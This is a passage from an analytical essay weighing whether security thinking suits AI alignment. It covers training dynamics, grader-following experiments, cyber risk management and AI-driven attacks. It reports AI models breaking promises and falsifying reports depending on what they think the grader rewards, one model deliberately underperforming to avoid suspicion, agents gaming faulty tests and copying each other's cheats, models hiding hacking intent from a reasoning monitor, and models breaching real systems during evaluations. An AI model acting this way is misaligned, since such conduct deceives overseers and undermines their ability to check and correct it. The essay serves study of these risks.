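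A related argument is that neural networks tolerate small errors. One wrong character can stop an ordinary program or create a security hole, but developers can often train a network on partly mislabelled data, or with a small bug in the training code, and get one that works nearly as well. If small errors do so little damage, treating each as a potential disaster looks like wasted effort. The reply is that this tolerance is evidence about a network's capabilities but not about its goals. A network that has learned to seek its grader's approval will also keep that goal despite a few bad labels.

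### Avoiding an adversary

Ben Pace, one of the people who run LessWrong, defended the comparison with security in a 2019 post, *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. In most engineering, people who understand a system better can make it both more useful and safer. Pace argued that this stops being true when something much more capable than its builders is looking for ways to use the system for other purposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, often says that bridge engineers have no separate field for bridges that stay up. Pace replied that a slightly faulty AI is like a bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them until it is free to collapse, and then brings down all the other bridges.

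His more useful example is a prison where the inmates do office work. The staff begin to watch office 17, rewarding good work there and punishing plots. The work in office 17 improves, but the inmates dig their tunnel from office 18, so the prison is no more secure. Pace feared that tools for seeing part of a network's reasoning would likewise make the network more useful without making it safer. But prisoners want to get out before anyone starts watching them, so Pace is assuming the hostile goal that Pope thinks training need not create.

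To explain where such a goal might come from, Pace cited Christiano, who had since described how training could produce one. Training tries a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Christiano did not know how often training would find such a policy.

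Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher whose remarks had prompted the post, answered that nobody has to defend against a powerful adversary that never comes into being. Since security is so difficult, he thought it better to prevent such an adversary from arising. He still saw a need for something like security thinking. If developers rely on a detector to stop an adversary from arising, for example, they need a lot of confidence in it, because a single random miss could produce a system that resists correction. But nothing is attacking the detector in the meantime. Shah concluded that developers need very low failure rates "in the absence of adversarial optimization", which sounds more like the reliability problem NASA faces than the security problem a bank faces.

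Another participant replied that MIRI also saw the search itself as the main problem and an adversary as a likely result of handling it badly. Shah then agreed that everyone was trying to avoid creating an adversary, but he was more hopeful about succeeding. He expected AI systems to have some failures short of catastrophe that people would learn from, and capable systems to pick up common sense and some human caution. He also thought that a design able to withstand a sudden jump in capability would take much more work, and that nobody could be sure there was time for it.

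### What training selects for

Pope is right that training has no aims, and recent work describes it with mathematics from the study of evolution, which has none either. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes the strength of a behaviour by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here π is the fraction of the model's attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is the behaviour's advantage (how far those attempts score above the average), and κη is a constant for the training recipe. θ is the behaviour's log-weight, which measures how strongly the model favours it. If two behaviours have the same advantage, but one appears in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%, training changes θ ten times as much for the first. Training doesn't reinforce a behaviour that never appears, however well it would have scored.

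Reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, can only reinforce behavior that a model already tries, whereas an attacker can work out an attack that nobody has tried. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) demonstrates this limitation in models that learn when to give up on a key, which usually works, and use a hammer. When one in 23 decisions in the initial training text showed the switch, nine out of ten runs learned to make it. When the switch was rare enough, RL kept rewarding the key and reduced the models' already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

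This gives Pope's side some support, but it doesn't rule out much. If a model tries a certain cheat once in a thousand attempts, a run of ten million attempts will include about 10,000 examples of it for the grader to reward.

A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a description of reward training leads to the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. Its simplest form is

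Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures a trait, w measures success, and a bar means an average. The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur together with success, whether or not it helps. Imagine 100 answers, of which 50 flatter the user. The grader looks only at correctness and passes 50 answers. By chance, 30 of those that pass contain flattery, compared with 20 of those that fail. If the next round copies only the successful answers, 60% of it will be flattering. The equation gives the same result, since a covariance of 0.05 divided by an average success of 0.5 is a rise of 0.1. In real language models, estimates from the equation closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

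Nothing was searching for this kind of unwanted flattery, so it fits the picture of an attacker badly. A prediction from Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) fits better. The paper introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and it predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many tasks. A trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless in a chemistry question, but working out what the grader wants helps with both. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which the rarer this kind of reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over.

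If that is correct, developers have a problem, because training on more varied tasks is the standard way to get rid of a narrow bad habit. The framework predicts which traits will spread under given pressures, but it doesn't imply that a model that attends to its grader wishes anyone harm.

### Siding with the grader

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. An AI that learned to spin a racing boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking, though it had no concept of reward. A model may also realise that it could fake its test results, but do the job properly because it expects that a grader would probably catch it. This is reward-seeking without hacking, and the good behaviour may stop if the grader is removed.

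Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) from a run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that wants to do what the developers intend. The researchers therefore had to make the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions.

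They did so with thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the copies write different code, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The team chose trivial preferences like these because neither option is better.

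The full experiment covered three points of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The team retrained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints and tested them on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities. The change was much smaller in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it had read. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

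The team then ran a less trivial test than the one with quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise, with about 300 runs in each case.

| Checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
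|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises before it was given any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. Documents in which the grader rewards finishing left the rate about the same, and documents in which the grader rewards honesty reduced it almost to zero. The late checkpoint was therefore able to keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it took the grader to reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

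Yudkowsky's side can fairly claim this as evidence. The training run was meant to make the model more capable, but it also made it more inclined to follow its grader against its developers. That looks like Christiano's second failure, in which developers train for one thing and get an agent that pursues another. Pope's side can point out that reward shaped the behaviour throughout, as he said it would.

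The experiment can't show why the model cares about its grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. Only the second kind would be a schemer of the sort Yudkowsky describes. They also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is real concealment, and a security team would treat it that way, but as far as anyone can tell, the model was trying to get a good mark.

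Reward training doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reward training, and found no effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the finding about o3. Højmark and colleagues also found differences between models. In one comparison, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reward hack shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 15 and 2.

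### Cheating without training

Some unintended behaviour appears without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through tasks on their own. Each agent got a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

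Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included that sentence, and 4 of 68 team agents cheated when theirs did not.

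When the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours and no work was labelled. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

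The models' weights stayed fixed, so these results don't directly show what training finds. They do show that an unintended route found by one agent can spread to others that would rarely have taken it alone, and that the others retain the method after the cheat is caught. Published exploits pose the same problem in security. But the agents had no visible grudge against anyone, and behaved more like new employees who notice that the office lets people cut corners.

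Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may be part of the reason, but mentions another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. So good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Alien motives and safe behaviour

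The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a position between the two sides in a 2025 essay on how human-like an AI's motives need to be, written in response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He allows that an AI's motives may be alien. But he thinks that to be safe, people need an AI that declines to go rogue in the situations it actually meets, not one they could trust with unlimited power, which is roughly what the Omni Test demands. The AI could decline for reasons no human would share.

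On this view, the task is easier than Yudkowsky claims, but still hard. Developers cannot safely train an AI in situations where it could really seize power, so they have to rely on training in other situations to make it behave well in those. The late o3 checkpoint shows why that is worrying. It mostly kept its promise after being given documents in which the grader rewards honesty, but an AI that could seize power might reasonably conclude that graders no longer mattered.

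### An experiment that could decide it

Training does find routes that developers didn't intend, at least in some models. The two sides still disagree about whether developers can solve the problem by correcting the score. Pope's view implies that they can, if they stop rewarding the bad actions. Yudkowsky expects the system to move to the nearest bad option still open.

A 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, which Vaid describes, supports Yudkowsky on this point. The researchers had a monitor that could detect reward hacking by reading a model's written reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimisation went on hacking but stopped writing down that they intended to. This required no hostility, because training favoured attempts that kept their reward by hiding the cheating from the monitor. Pope could reply that the researchers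 were still rewarding cheating whenever the monitor missed it.

To answer him, researchers would have to train the same starting model in two ways, once with a careless grader and once with a grader that never rewards cheating, and repeat this with larger and larger models. They could then use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to convince each model that nobody is grading its work any more and that cheating would go unnoticed. If the carefully trained models stay honest, and the larger ones are at least as honest as the smaller ones, then training is a matter of rewarding the right things and an attacker is a poor analogy for it. If the carefully trained models start to cheat, and the larger ones hide it better, then careful training has produced the adversary that the security mindset assumes.

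## How working defenders judge risk

Pope and Yudkowsky disagree about whether training will create an adversary, but people who run security for a company already have adversaries, and more weaknesses than they can fix. Many of them decide what to fix by comparing the harm each weakness is likely to cause with the cost of fixing it. Christiano's point that work on one problem leaves less time for another would seem obvious to them.

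### From inventory to recovery

Security teams work in a cycle. They list what they have to protect, consider who might attack it, rank the weaknesses, fix some, and accept others. Then they watch for attacks, respond to them, and restore whatever the attackers damaged.

The imaginary company with 600 employees has a warehouse that depends on an old computer to print shipping labels, and the manufacturer has stopped issuing patches for it. According to the team's inventory, nothing leaves the warehouse when this computer is down. The most likely attackers are ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand money for the key. They could use the old computer to reach the rest of the network, even though they have no use for shipping labels.

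Replacing the computer would cost $60,000 and close the warehouse for two days just before Christmas. Instead, the team blocks it from contacting anything except the printer and the order system, which costs almost nothing. The operations director signs a form accepting the remaining risk until March, which security people call risk acceptance. The form gives the reason for the decision and a date for reviewing it, and the person who signs is the one whose budget will suffer if the decision is wrong.

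The remaining steps assume that someone will get in anyway. The team sets an alarm to go off if the label computer tries to contact an unfamiliar machine. Even a minor alarm deserves a prompt check, because some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another gang. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), a yearly report from Google's incident-response business, found that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If the alarm is real, the team disconnects the computer, closes any accounts the intruder used and works out what else the intruder reached. Then it restores damaged systems from backups. Ransomware gangs now look for backups to delete, so Mandiant advises companies to keep copies that nobody can alter from the ordinary network.

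A company with good backups can fail to prevent an attack and still stay in business, but Yudkowsky is mainly worried about a failure that leaves nobody able to recover.

### Which flaws to fix first

Microsoft's November release shows why teams rank flaws. When it came out, attackers were using one of the 1,093 flaws it fixed. They may start using more, since attackers study patches to learn what they fix, but most published flaws never appear in any known attack.

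Two public resources help with the ranking. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists only flaws that attackers have used. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use each published flaw in the next 30 days. A team can multiply this probability by the damage an attack would do on its own network. The figures in this table are invented.

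| Flaw | Chance of attack in 30 days | Damage | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email program; attackers already use it | 30% | $500,000 | $150,000 | Fix today |
| Public web server; attack code is circulating | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 | Fix this week |
| Internal database; official rating "critical" | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 | Fix in the next scheduled update |
| Label printer; a malformed file crashes it | 0.01% | $5,000 | 50 cents | Accept |

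The database flaw has a high official rating because of what an attacker could do with it, but it ranks third because the attacker would already need to be inside the network. Nobody at the company will ever spend time on the printer.

OpenBSD's developers treat every bug that can crash the system as a security hole. They write the software, so each repair protects everyone who runs it, and they can't know what all those people keep on their machines. A company that runs software other people wrote has less reason to repair every bug, because it pays for testing and downtime with each repair and protects only itself. An AI developer is in both positions. It builds a model that millions of people may use, which is a reason to adopt OpenBSD's standard, but it also runs other companies' software on its office network.

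Ranking flaws helps only if somebody then fixes the ones at the top, and often nobody does. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue that affected them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers are known to exploit these flaws, so few sensible rankings would put them last. The typical organisation had 50% more of them to fix than the year before, and Verizon blames the delay on this increase, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). A company that says it has accepted a risk may simply not have got round to fixing the flaw.

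### An $80,000 control

Suppose a certain kind of break-in would cost a company $2 million and has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The average loss is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000 a year. A supplier offers a control (any measure that reduces a risk) that would halve the chance of a break-in. The control would save an average of $50,000 a year but cost $80,000, so the company is right to refuse it.

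If the same break-in would cost $200 million, the average yearly loss is $10 million. The control then saves $5 million a year for the same $80,000, so the company buys it. The control is worth buying once a break-in would cost more than $3.2 million. Working defenders can therefore use the same calculation for large losses as for small ones, and it justifies spending more when the potential loss is larger.

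Alignment writers can accept this arithmetic and still deny that it settles the matter for AI, because accepting a risk assumes that one can recover from the loss. A company with a 5% yearly chance of losing $2 million should expect that loss about once in 20 years, and it can recover. But if the break-in would destroy the company, its chance of surviving 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With the control, which cuts the yearly chance to 2.5%, it is 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. An average yearly cost doesn't show this difference, because a company that no longer exists can't make up the loss in good years.

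In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral applies this kind of test to the merchant drones. She asks whether the drones carry only a limited part of the company's cash each day, and whether the company could reimburse every customer if everything in transit vanished. She also asks whether someone checks paper receipts against the electronic records daily, so that the company would notice a problem before it was too late. Amber answers no. Coral's questions suggest that Yudkowsky does not object to accepting a risk when the loss is limited, the company can repay it and somebody would notice in time.

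That narrows the disagreement to which AI failures meet those conditions. A shop can refund customers its chatbot overcharged. A lab may survive the theft of a model, but it can't recall the copies. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would fail every part of Coral's test, so anyone who thinks such a system is likely has good reason to reject the company's way of deciding. Someone who thinks it very unlikely still has to estimate the chance and justify the estimate.

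### Schneier on worst cases

Two years after his essay on the security mindset, Schneier attacked people who think too much about disaster in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010). He described a conference where a moderator asked a panel of security leaders for their nightmare scenarios. They named large attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system. Schneier said his own nightmare scenario was that people would keep talking about theirs.

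Schneier objected to worst-case thinking for four reasons. People who reason this way dwell on extreme and improbable harms without weighing them against the benefits. They assume that anyone who wants to do something must first prove that disaster is impossible. They can justify opposite policies, since a new nuclear power station might melt down but a country without one might run short of power and fall into anarchy. And their approach encourages ignorance, because they fill the gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine. Schneier complained that "possibilistic thinking" about what could go wrong was replacing any effort to estimate how likely it was.

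Schneier's 2008 and 2010 essays are about different stages of the work. In 2008 he praised people who notice that a stranger could have live ants sent to someone else's house. In 2010 he wanted people to ask how likely a harm is before they spend money on preventing it. Noticing a weakness takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to fixing it. The essays conflict only if every weakness noticed has to be fixed, which is OpenBSD's policy and close to Coral's. Yudkowsky can therefore cite Schneier to support looking for failures, but not to support treating each one as urgent.

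Schneier also proposed that people who want a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Both sides of the AI debate can use this rule, because a company that builds a system more capable than any before it is proposing a change, and so is a government that would stop it. Under Schneier's second objection, though, the company would not have to prove that a catastrophe is impossible.

One reader of the blog version, Schneier's *Worst-Case Thinking*, pointed out that nobody knows the probability of an event that has hardly ever happened, and that an invented figure can be worse than admitting ignorance. His example was the elegant mathematics that banks used to price mortgage securities before the financial crisis. Another reader, commenting while oil from a broken well was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, said the industry had dismissed such an accident as unthinkable.

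A reader called Joe defended Schneier with the example of earthquakes. Engineers study past earthquakes and write building codes for forces of that size, revising them as they learn more. A worst-case thinker would require every building in the United States to withstand the most violent shaking imaginable, and hardly anyone could afford to build. The argument works well for earthquakes, which have left plenty of records, but less well for a technology that has no record of disasters to study.

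Another reader explained why a huge potential loss isn't enough to justify a precaution. A comet that destroyed North America would do so much damage that any probability above zero would put comets at the top of the list of risks. He suggested also considering the cost of the defence and how well it would work. Defending against the comet would be ruinously expensive and almost useless, so comets drop off the list. The same reasoning applies to catastrophic risks from AI. Even a small reduction in the probability of a catastrophe is valuable because the damage would be so great, but someone still has to show that a proposed measure would produce that reduction.

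Lamont Granquist saw worst-case thinking lead people at his workplace to spend time on flaws that were dangerous only in theory, while they ignored weak passwords that an intruder might use. Anyone who imagined a disaster and blocked it would not be fired, he wrote, and nobody held them responsible for the work that their precautions prevented.

### "POC or GTFO"

Security researchers discourage imaginary threats by telling anyone who reports a weakness "POC or GTFO", a rude way of saying to produce a proof of concept or go away. A proof of concept is a working demonstration that someone can exploit the weakness. In *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*, lc recommended this attitude to LessWrong readers. "Wordcelism" is internet slang for relying too much on clever words.

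According to lc, someone who predicts a breach looks wise if it happens, and if it doesn't, everyone will have forgotten the prediction within three years. Nobody notices when a large company isn't hit by ransomware. Security researchers also earn more for frightening discoveries, and journalists get a story. Beginners are especially easy to fool, since they keep finding attacks that almost work but fail because of small details that competent engineers chose with attackers in mind. lc thinks attacks like Rowhammer, which tampers with a computer's memory through the physical properties of its chips, usually fail this way. lc also thinks security researchers often do what chess players call "seeing ghosts", which means defending against threats that aren't there.

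lc illustrates the benefit of a demonstration with an invented conversation from the 1980s. A man at a party warns the programmer of fingerd, a small network service, that the language he uses makes it easy to corrupt a computer's memory. He guesses that an attacker could overwrite the program's code. The programmer agrees to make the code impossible to overwrite, and both of them go away satisfied. They have defended the program against an attack that wouldn't have worked, and left it open to one that would.

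In lc's second version, the programmer asks for a proof of concept. The man spends eight weeks on it and discovers that his first idea was wrong. His demonstration uses a program that sets aside 64 bytes for a password but never checks the password's length. A much longer password spills into the neighbouring memory and replaces the address the program jumps to next. The attacker can use this to make the program run instructions hidden in the password and take control of the machine. Once they understand the attack, the two men decide to stop the computer from running anything stored in that part of its memory.

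Even in this version, Robert Morris, the student whose program disabled much of the real internet in 1988, gets past the new defence with a cleverer technique. lc says both men lacked the security mindset and should have changed the language or the compiler to make memory corruption impossible. Coral would agree. The demonstration corrected their understanding of the attack but did not help them rule out the whole class of attacks.

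Applying the norm to alignment is awkward because the most serious claims concern systems that don't exist. One commenter wrote that he wouldn't want anyone to build a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence, and suggested that people with only an argument should at least admit they are unsure. Another said the post had made him suspicious of any argument for AI doom without an empirical story.

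lc's norm does give credit for a demonstration on a toy program, and alignment researchers now have some demonstrations on real models. When the late o3 checkpoint broke or kept its promises according to what its grader rewarded, that was a proof of concept for reward-seeking. It was not one for a model that tries to seize power. The norm is a good filter when people can build a small and harmless version of the failure. If a failure appears only in systems that are already too capable to control, waiting for the demonstration means waiting for the accident.

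### Fraud that companies live with

Some of the best objections to Yudkowsky's dialogue about the merchant drones came from its own readers, who knew of businesses that had survived with imperfect security. One had worked for a consultancy that helped companies prevent fraud. This reader said that thieves already have most people's credit card details, yet few people know anyone who has lost more than $1,000, and banks can refund the money. Companies spend much less on prevention than Schneier would like. Fraud costs them a tiny part of their yearly budget, and although losses 100 times as large would ruin them, they consider such losses unlikely.

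A reader argued that if the security experts were right, the global financial system should be about to collapse. If they were wrong, the reader said, a mindset that suits designing one piece of software doesn't suit a large organisation deciding where to spend money. Someone replied that many small holes are a reason to doubt one's own estimates, since fraud might suddenly grow, and that other companies' apparent calm isn't reassuring when nobody is paying them to worry.

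PayPal is a more direct counterexample to Coral, who thinks a project is hopeless if its leader doesn't worry about attackers from the start. Another reader pointed out that PayPal's founders didn't know at first that they would have to deal with fraud, and that the company succeeded largely because it became so good at fighting it. PayPal shows that people can learn security late. But it would have passed at least part of Coral's test, and it had the chance to learn from its early losses because they were sums of money it could count and afford.

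The same reader disputed Coral's claim that everything an attacker can touch must be secure. Qubes, an operating system, runs programs in separate compartments, so that someone who breaks into one doesn't automatically reach the others. Its designers have to make the separation secure, but they can tolerate mistakes in the programs. A third reader admired Qubes but noted that it can't protect the data inside a compartment that an attacker has already entered, and that attackers can sometimes learn about other compartments without breaking into them. Qubes weakens Coral's claim about how much must be secure, but it supports her advice to put security experts in charge from the beginning, because it was run that way.

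### How intruders get in

If defenders judge risk well, they should be working on the weaknesses that intruders actually use. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year ending in late 2025. Of these, 31% began with a software flaw, 16% with phishing (false messages that trick the recipient), and 13% with stolen login details. Human action or error played a part in 62%, and a supplier or other outside company in 48%. One breach can fall into several of these groups.

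Mandiant's figures are similar, although its clients tend to have more serious trouble. In 2025, attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of its cases, phone calls from impostors in 11%, and emails in 6%. For cloud services, which companies rent instead of running their own machines, Mandiant attributed 23% of intrusions to phone calls, 17% to outside companies, 16% to stolen login details, 14% to insiders, and only 6% to software flaws, according to SecurityWeek (2026). A company that runs entirely on cloud services but sets its priorities by the general figures would spend too much on patches and too little on training its help desk.

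Few of these intrusions required an attack nobody had imagined. Verizon also found that when criminals used AI to develop malicious software, they mostly reproduced well-known techniques. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved a technique with at most one known earlier example. The ordinary work of patching, checking accounts and questioning odd phone calls addresses most of what these reports describe, but defenders would have to do it faster, and AI is shortening the time available.

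### New attackers and old weaknesses

In September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates because AI had found so many flaws. Officials had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks, but by late November they had. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a statement from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on attackers who use AI agents to search for ways into systems. The agents are fast, cheap and persistent, and they learn from their failures. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they were exploiting was new, and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

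This strongly supports the people who do the dull work, but it is less comforting for people who have been accepting risks. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that an attacker might once have overlooked for years. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, blamed the danger on weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find on an enormous scale.

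His warning affects one number in the company's calculation, the probability of a break-in. If AI raises the yearly chance of the $2 million break-in from 5% to 10%, the $80,000 control saves an expected $100,000 and is worth buying. It is worth buying at any chance above 8%. Many of the forms that managers signed in 2024 rest on probabilities that no longer hold. The NCSC drew this conclusion on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

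KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, although the exercise contained no planted flaw. The result prompted the NCSC to advise organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. The median organisation in Verizon's study took 43 days to patch. The result is also a reason to rely less on the November statement, which described the attacks of that autumn. Models that can break into a system without a planted flaw may soon not need old weaknesses.

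Over the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Missing restrictions were another cause. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes a testing incident, reported by the AI Security Institute, in which nobody had restricted the agents' access to the open internet. Human review and good security practice limited the damage.

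A working defender would recognise both causes and know that somebody should have removed the exposed login details and blocked the connection to the internet. But most companies' threat models don't include a product that breaks into other people's computers while its makers are testing it, an omission the alignment writers had been pointing out for years. The two groups' views of these incidents are compatible, because the defenders were right about the weaknesses and the alignment writers were right about what might exploit them.

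### Intruders whom nobody notices

All these figures describe intrusions that somebody discovered, and some organisations presumably have intruders that nobody has noticed. Criminals are much easier to discover than spies. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and attackers informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Across all Mandiant's investigations, only 52% of organisations found the first evidence themselves, and another 34% heard from an outsider such as the police or a supplier.

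Spies try to stay in the networks they break into. In Mandiant's cases from 2025, the median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that lets intruders return at will, averaged 393 days. Many companies delete their activity logs after 90 days. If one of them discovered a BRICKSTORM intrusion of average length, it would have no record of the first 300 days, including the day the intruder arrived.

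Statistics on how intruders get in are incomplete. Mandiant calculates its percentages only from investigations that identified the route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), so the most patient intruders are the most likely to be missing. Verizon acknowledges that secrecy often keeps it from learning the details of an incident. The NCSC, too, could count only the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. It described these as noisy and easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be quieter.

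The share of breaches motivated by espionage also depends on what the victim has. In Verizon's data, spying was a motive in 2% of breaches in healthcare and 3% in finance, but 15% in manufacturing and 21% in education. A hospital holds records that criminals can sell or lock, while a university or a factory may hold research that another country wants. An AI lab is more like the university, and its most valuable secret is a file that a thief can copy.

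A lab that based its security budget on the average breach would mostly prepare for criminals. It would need those defenses, because criminals will certainly attack, and the same patches and account checks also make a spy's work harder. But the lab could learn very little from that average about a foreign intelligence service, whose successes may never enter the data. Proposals for graded security levels at AI labs therefore start from the strongest attacker a lab intends to keep out.

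## Whether skills and methods carry over

An AI lab has to keep out spies and also build a system that does what the lab intends. It might hope that people who are good at one job would be good at the other. The alignment writers who borrowed the phrase "security mindset" assumed something similar, and the security veteran elspood agreed with them but called the comparison an intuition. Whether they are right depends partly on what the mindset consists of and on whether security methods suit a system that can do harm when nobody is attacking it.

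### Three habits under one name

For *The security mindset* (2023), Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a short description of the mindset. They concluded that it has three connected parts: monitoring for anything odd, investigating whether there is a flaw behind an oddity, and evaluating how much the flaw matters in its wider context.

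The imaginary company's analyst did all three when she noticed the unexplained server, found the departed developer's open account behind it, and decided to close the account at once. The team left the flaw in the label printer alone, although it was just as real.

According to Schoenmakers and colleagues, the three parts differ in how they develop and how they affect people. The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset, but they also described strain on their mental health, tension at work and harm to their personal relationships. Earlier writing on the subject had not mentioned these problems.

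Everyone in the sample already believed they had the mindset, so the interviews show how such people see themselves. Interviews can't show whether these people find more flaws than colleagues who make no such claim, or how well they would do at alignment.

Evaluating is the hardest part to find in the alignment accounts. Coral did not want to have to study where undeliverable email ends up. She does ask how much money the merchant drones carry, which is a kind of evaluation, but she uses it to decide whether a company may relax its standards. She says little about which of 50 flaws to fix first.

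Schneier left evaluation out as well. When the student in his example wondered who else could have collected her car, Schneier found the questions of the dealership's liability and insurance interesting but classed them as "domain expertise". The important point for him was that she had noticed the weakness and questioned it. The alignment writers therefore borrowed a version of the mindset that already consisted mostly of monitoring and investigating.

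This matters because evaluating probably carries over least well. Someone who habitually asks what a design takes for granted can ask it about a bank or about an AI's scoring rule. But to judge how serious the answer is, they need to know what the bank's insurance covers, or how likely the AI is to learn a particular cheat in training. A security veteran would have to learn the latter from scratch, and an alignment researcher in charge of patching would have just as much to learn about the company's servers.

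### Different attitudes for different jobs

Arne Padmos rejected the idea of a single security mindset in *Against Mindset*, a 2018 workshop paper. He argued that security people had come to believe, with little evidence, that one attitude lets a person think like an attacker. He proposed several attitudes instead, each linked to a role in designing, building or running a system, and showed how teachers could use them to plan courses. On this view, someone who breaks into test systems needs a different attitude from someone who reviews access lists.

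*Human Factors in the Cybersecurity of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2019 review, lends this some support by citing a finding that the best cybersecurity teams have members who specialise in particular roles. But specialists may have had more practice, so the finding doesn't show that their attitudes differ.

Alignment writers also divide the mindset when they describe it in detail. Coral thinks many people have ordinary paranoia without deep security. LessWrong's wiki entry, *Security Mindset*, warns that someone could go on finding and patching flaws in a design forever, and it distinguishes the frame of mind for finding flaws from the one for building a tight argument that a system is safe. If that is right, a long record of breaking into things is poor evidence that someone can build such an argument. Alignment researchers badly need that skill, since they have plenty of broken proposals and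 no design that they agree is safe.

### Whether anyone can teach it

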